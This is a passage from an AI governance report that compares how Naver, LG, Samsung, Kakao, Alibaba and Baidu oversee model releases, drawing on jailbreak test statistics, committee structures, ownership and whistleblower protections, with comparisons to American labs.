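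The gap between the three leading labs and the other companies is also much clearer in what they document than in how their models behave. In risk assessment, the three leaders have a C+ and Alibaba has an F. In current harms, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have a C and Alibaba is one step lower, with a C-. Alibaba's Qwen scored higher than all three leaders' models on HELM Safety, and Google's Gemini was as willing as Qwen to answer hazardous virology questions.

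Tests of DeepSeek's models are the best evidence for the regional explanation. In 2025, CAISI found that these models gave harmful help in 95 to 100 percent of tests using public jailbreaks, compared with 5 to 12 percent for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The American group included gpt-oss, which also has open weights, so openness alone probably does not explain the difference. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) similarly reports that jailbreaks succeeded 45 percent of the time against one DeepSeek model and hardly ever against Claude.

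DeepSeek's results are a poor guide to Alibaba's Qwen models. On the HELM test of resistance to jailbreaks, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.68 and Qwen scored 0.99, the same as GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 also withstood jailbreaks better than the other Chinese open models that CAISI tested. A buyer who ruled out Qwen because of DeepSeek's results would be judging it by its country of origin, even though Qwen has its own test results.

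These results don't show how the Korean companies would rate, because all three Asian places went to Chinese firms. The institute chose companies mainly by their models' rank on Arena on 11 April 2026 and their continued investment in frontier AI, and it wanted at least one from each of North America, Europe and Asia. It plans to cover more regions. It has already published its full survey questions, so Naver, LG, Samsung and Kakao could answer them publicly without waiting for an invitation.

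## Who can delay or stop a release

Each of the six conglomerates has a team or committee for AI ethics or safety, but only Kakao has published a rule that forbids a release after a bad test result. There is no known public case of any of these bodies delaying or cancelling a launch.

### Five questions about a governance chart

Companies usually explain their oversight with a chart of committees. To find out what those committees can do, a reader can ask:

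1. Who makes the final decision to release a model or service?
2. Can anyone else block it?
3. To whom do the safety staff report, and is that person also responsible for sales or launch dates?
4. Does the board see the test results?
5. Can employees raise a concern without risking their jobs?

Whether a safety team can block a release depends on what happens by default, which an organization chart rarely shows. Suppose a company plans to launch a shopping agent on Monday, and on Friday its testers find that the agent reveals other customers' addresses in 4 of 200 attempts. If every launch needs the safety team's approval, the head of the shopping service has to persuade the team or its superiors over the weekend. If the team only gives advice, the launch goes ahead unless the team can reach a senior executive who is willing to stop it.

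A board committee may meet only a few times a year, so it can't settle many disputes over releases. It can set the rule for deciding them in advance and check whether managers follow it, but to check, it needs the test results and not just a list of achievements.

| Company | Safety or ethics body | Next level up | Published power to hold a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naver | AI Safety Center | Board's risk management committee | None for the Center |
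| LG | AI Ethics Office, AI Safety Task Force | AI Ethics Committee of internal executives | Final decisions on ethical issues; no mention of releases |
| Samsung | AI Ethics Council | Board's sustainability committee | None |
| Kakao | AI safety department | Company-wide risk committee, then the chief executive | A high risk rating forbids release |
| Alibaba | Technology ethics committee | Unclear; two board committees oversee the subject | None |
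| Baidu | Technology ethics committee | Unclear | None |

### Naver's three layers

Naver divides responsibility for its 2026 framework among three layers. Service teams, the first layer, plan services and develop models under the guidance of the AI Safety Center. Naver set up the Center in March 2026 as part of the second layer, under the chief corporate responsibility officer. The board's risk management committee, the third layer, makes the final decision on AI safety matters.

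Naver's arrangement is better than most of the others in two ways. The Center's staff do not report to the head of search or cloud, so their manager is less likely to have a stake in a launch date. Naver is also the only one of the six companies that names a board committee as the final decision-maker on AI safety.

Naver describes the Center's work as support, management and training, and does not give it the power to block a launch. It calls the Center independent but does not explain who can dismiss its head, or whether the Center can go to the board if the responsibility officer disagrees with it. Naver does not specify which matters must go to the board committee. In the example of the leaking shopping agent, a service team could probably launch on Monday without breaking any published rule. Naver could fix this by requiring the Center's approval for any service that fails a safety evaluation,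 with an appeal to the board committee.

### LG's internal committee

At LG AI Research, an AI Ethics Committee of the institute's executives reviews ethical issues and makes the final decisions. Below it, the AI Ethics Office runs impact assessments and coordinates policy. In 2025, LG launched an AI Safety Task Force of specialists in ethics, models and services to make EXAONE safer.

A mixed team like this can fix faults quickly, because the person who finds a problem works beside the person who can retrain the model. It is less useful as a check on a launch, since some of its members may be helping to meet the deadline, and the executives above them may have the same conflict of interest. LG does not name the committee's members, and the committee has no outsiders to help decide when safety and speed conflict.

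Ethics officers from across LG meet every quarter as a working group, but only to consult one another. The group's published role includes no power to delay or stop a release, even if LG Electronics wanted to put an EXAONE model into a home appliance against the institute's advice.

LG AI Research also assesses products for an ethics certificate from the IEEE, an engineering association. It assessed the ThinQ On home hub, made by its sister company LG Electronics, and the hub became the first AI product to receive the certificate. The hub may well deserve it, but an assessor from outside the LG group would have been more convincing.

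LG has at least reported fixing a problem in ChatEXAONE, which could suggest harmful follow-up questions. The fix shows that LG's developers act on what testers find, but it isn't evidence that anyone could delay a release.

### Samsung's council

Samsung's safety framework names only one responsible body, the AI Strategy Team, and does not give it the power to halt a release.

Samsung Electronics' *AI Ethics Principles* describes an AI Ethics Council that supports and supervises development. The council includes the research division and the compliance team, and it reports important issues to a sustainability committee of the board. Including compliance staff is sensible because their careers depend less on product launches.

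But Samsung does not define what counts as an important issue. A red team's finding that Gauss gives useful answers about pathogens might qualify, or the council might treat it as a routine fault for the developers to fix. None of the six committees on Samsung Electronics' *Board Committees* page has AI in its name. Samsung notifies every director of each item a committee approves, and any director may then call a board meeting. A director could therefore reopen a decision, but only if the issue had reached a committee.

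### Kakao's chain of approval

Kakao has three levels of oversight: its AI safety department, a committee for company-wide risks, and what Asia Business Daily calls the highest decision-making body. Under Kakao's release rule, the chief executive gives final approval. The chief executive also wants new products, so the rule's effectiveness depends on the ratings from the levels below.

Kakao has given more detail about how it handles privacy, and its approach would be a good model for AI. According to Kakao, the head of the privacy department attends weekly meetings of the company-wide risk committee, which reports directly to the chief executive and refers matters to the board when it considers this necessary. Kakao also links the chief privacy officer's pay to data protection goals. If the AI safety lead had the same weekly access and the same kind of pay, that person would lose money if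 a launch went badly, which would counter at least some of the pressure from the product teams.

Another body, the AI & Technology Ethics Subcommittee, works on policy for the whole group. *Kakao Launches External Advisory Panel on AI Ethics* (Lee, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the subcommittee gained an outside panel of seven experts in subjects including law, philosophy and children's rights. The panel will advise on standards, not on particular releases. Kakao has promised to reflect the advice in its policies and to publish the panel's activities.

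One of its members, Kim Myung-ju, heads South Korea's AI Safety Institute, whose only published evaluation is of one of Kakao's Kanana models. That evaluation came out before the panel existed, so the appointment can't have influenced it. But if the institute tests another Kanana model, its director will be advising the company under review. Kakao and the institute could deal with this by keeping Kim out of any such evaluation and saying so publicly.

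### Alibaba's gatekeeper and Baidu's model committee

When Alibaba formed its technology ethics committee, its chief technology officer, Cheng Li, said the committee aimed "to become a gatekeeper for tech innovation", according to Alibaba Cloud. Cheng was to head the committee, which would include seven independent experts and staff from research, legal and compliance. The independent experts are an advantage over LG's committee. But a chief technology officer is an awkward choice of gatekeeper, because the same person is normally responsible for releasing new technology.

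A University of Hong Kong (2025) biography lists an Alibaba researcher as the committee's head researcher, so the committee still existed in September 2025, but it is hard to tell how active it is now. Alibaba's *Responsible tech for a sustainable future* describes a working group on technology ethics under a sustainability steering committee, which also has working groups on supply chains and on diversity and inclusion. According to Alibaba's *Business integrity*, the board's sustainability committee and its compliance and risk committee oversee such matters. These sources do not establish who could have delayed or stopped the release of Qwen4-Max.

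Baidu set up a technology ethics committee in November 2023 and published AI governance principles in August 2024, according to the investor Federated Hermes. In November 2025 it created two model development departments that report directly to the chief executive, Robin Li (Pandaily, *Baidu Establishes Two New Large Model R&D Departments Reporting Directly to CEO*, 2025). In May 2026 it added a model committee, which covers everything from technology planning and training to business use and probably has a more commercial mandate, according to CnTechPost's *Baidu steps up AI offensive with new model committee* (2026).

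Baidu's ethics committee is a useful check if it has to approve a model before the model committee can release it. If it only publishes principles, the people responsible for making money from models also decide when they are safe enough. It would help if Baidu explained which committee or executive approved the release of ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base without safety training.

### Who has stopped a release

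The lack of public cases at the six groups is weak evidence that their committees never stop anything. Companies seldom announce delays to products nobody was expecting, and a good review may change a service long before it has a launch date. Naver reviewed its AI Tab from design to launch, and the review could have led to many changes that outsiders never heard about. Before launching its Kanana app, Kakao took steps to check it against privacy law and planned a safety model to block attempts to extract other people's phone numbers, Asia Business Daily reported in March 2025. Kakao did not connect the check to any delay.

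These companies could publish how many launches their reviews delayed, changed or cancelled each year, without naming the products. LG already counts the remedies that its project teams failed to carry out.

The clearest recent stops came from governments, after the products had been released. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. The suspension lasted until 1 July. The Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025) reported that DeepSeek withdrew its chatbot apps from South Korean app stores in February 2025 while it dealt with the privacy regulator's concerns. No such order could recall open weights, so the company's own decision to release matters more for models like K-EXAONE or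 ERNIE.

### How ownership affects the answer

Committees work within limits that the owners set. In South Korea, controlling shareholders dominate management even at listed companies, according to Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026 Comparisons* (2026), a legal guide. The Lee family controls Samsung and the Koo family controls LG, each through shareholdings that link many companies. Kakao's founder, Kim Beom-su, remains its dominant shareholder. Naver's founder, Lee Hae-jin, owns only a small part of the company but returned as chair of the board in 2025.

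A controlling family could be good for safety. It expects to own the company for decades, and it can order a delay that a manager worried about the next quarter would resist. It can also overrule the heads of the phone and appliance divisions, which an ethics office cannot do. But it can overrule the ethics office too. If LG's chairman wants a frontier-level EXAONE model by January, a committee of LG executives is unlikely to refuse.

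The law does little to change this balance. South Korea does not generally require companies to have an AI committee or directors who know about AI, according to Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026). But directors have a personal reason to ask questions. In the guide's Korean chapter, Park, Cho and colleagues (2026) warn that directors are most exposed when a board fails to ensure that the company has suitable systems for managing AI risks. This encourages boards to approve a framework, but perhaps not to do anything more.

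In February 2024, Kakao's CA Council, a coordinating body that Kim then co-chaired, agreed that committees would review the risks of matters such as new investments and share sales before affiliates made final decisions, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kakao CA Council Forms 5 Committees...Strengthening Affiliate Control*. Kakao could require the same kind of review before an affiliate releases a powerful model. This could be proposed to Kakao's independent Compliance and Trust Committee, which discussed stronger AI governance with about 30 representatives of affiliates in June 2026, according to *Kakao Compliance Committee Accelerates Efforts to Enhance Compliance Management* (Kim, 2026).

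Baidu concentrates authority in Li, its co-founder, chairman and chief executive (Fan, 2025, *Baidu advances AI with new Kunlun chips and Ernie 5.0 model*), who also holds shares with ten votes each. Li proposed Baidu's four principles of AI ethics, the highest of which is "safety and controllability". Baidu can stop a launch faster than almost any rival if Li takes that principle seriously, but nobody below Li can insist on it if Li does not.

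Alibaba spreads control more widely. A partnership of senior managers can nominate a majority of the directors, which lets insiders keep their influence without owning most of the shares. Even so, six of the ten directors were independent at the end of March 2026, according to Alibaba's *Standardizing Corporate Governance*. Independent directors can ask for Qwen's test results, but they rely on managers to tell them about problems.

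Founder control is not peculiar to Asia. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Google's founders do at Alphabet.

### Structures meant to restrain shareholders

Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to limit investors' influence. Both are public benefit corporations, so their directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit.

Anthropic also has the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. The trust can select and remove a growing share of the directors, eventually a majority. It influences releases slowly, by choosing directors and requesting outside reviews, but its published powers do not include blocking a particular model. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement.

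OpenAI's nonprofit foundation controls the business and held shares worth about $130 billion after the October 2025 restructuring. In 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control, but it dropped the idea after public opposition. The foundation's mission is broader than profit, yet its wealth depends on the company's success, a conflict that Anthropic's trustees do not have.

OpenAI has the more direct way to delay a release. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety across the company, and OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee could delay a launch until the company had addressed the committee's concerns. OpenAI's leadership still makes day-to-day decisions and can override the Safety Advisory Group. The Future of Life Institute wants the company to remove that power.

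Google DeepMind is the closest American equivalent of LG AI Research or Naver Cloud, because it is a research organisation inside a much larger company whose other divisions are waiting for its models. The institute could not identify any internal body that can halt a deployment independently of Google's executives. DeepMind's frameworks and tests are far more detailed than those of the Korean groups, but it is hardly easier to tell who at DeepMind can delay or stop a release.

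These legal structures can also disappear. xAI became a benefit corporation in April 2023 and ended that status in May 2024 without announcing it.

### Whether staff can speak up

If managers ignore a warning, employees may be the only people who know about it. The Future of Life Institute found that only two of the nine companies it graded, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published their full whistleblower policies. It also scored the quality of each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, using public documents and answers to its survey. The table gives the average scores for five of the companies.

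| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Investigations | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Checks on whether the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Rules specific to AI safety | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 0.5 |

Google scored well without a public policy because it described its rules in the survey. Alibaba did not answer the survey, and missing information counted as zero, so its score of 0.5 is partly due to its lack of response. Alibaba's code of ethics does tell employees to report violations to a compliance officer and forbids retaliation. But it has no provisions for AI, and an engineer who thought Qwen4-Max was too dangerous to release might have no violation to report.

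Even the better policies are incomplete. None of the nine companies promises to monitor for retaliation for a year after an investigation ends, when a manager might quietly deny someone a promotion. Anthropic allows anonymous two-way reporting but has no separate channel for complaints about its most senior executives, while OpenAI has such a channel but doesn't offer anonymous two-way reporting.

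Employees of the American labs also have stronger legal protection. California's SB 53 protects covered staff who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the Act. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. China has no comparable framework for protecting whistleblowers, according to the institute.

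Alibaba's best-known case of an employee speaking out concerned sexual assault, not AI. In August 2021 an employee publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault, after the company had failed to act on her internal complaints. Alibaba fired the manager and promised not to tolerate harassment. That November it dismissed the employee, accusing her of spreading false information and damaging its reputation. It also dismissed ten people who had publicised the matter internally. The case is five years old and Alibaba may have changed, but an engineer would have good reason to consider it before raising doubts about a model.

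A good written policy doesn't prevent disputes. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", saying an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said he was told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

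Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to give an evaluator necessary information. The institute's scores from three months earlier point to a weakness in OpenAI's policy. OpenAI got 0 out of 10 for protecting staff who report AI risks to outside safety bodies and regulators, while Anthropic and Google got 10. SB 53 may not help in such a case, because METR is a nonprofit and not a public authority. A clear written rule on what researchers may tell evaluators would protect the researchers and make a real breach easier to prove.

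No similar comparison exists for the Korean companies. South Korea has a general law that protects people who report breaches of certain statutes in the public interest, but the Seoul commitments are not a statute. If a Naver engineer reported that the company had never carried out the quarterly reviews promised in its 2024 framework, the law might not protect the engineer, who would then have to rely on the company's goodwill.
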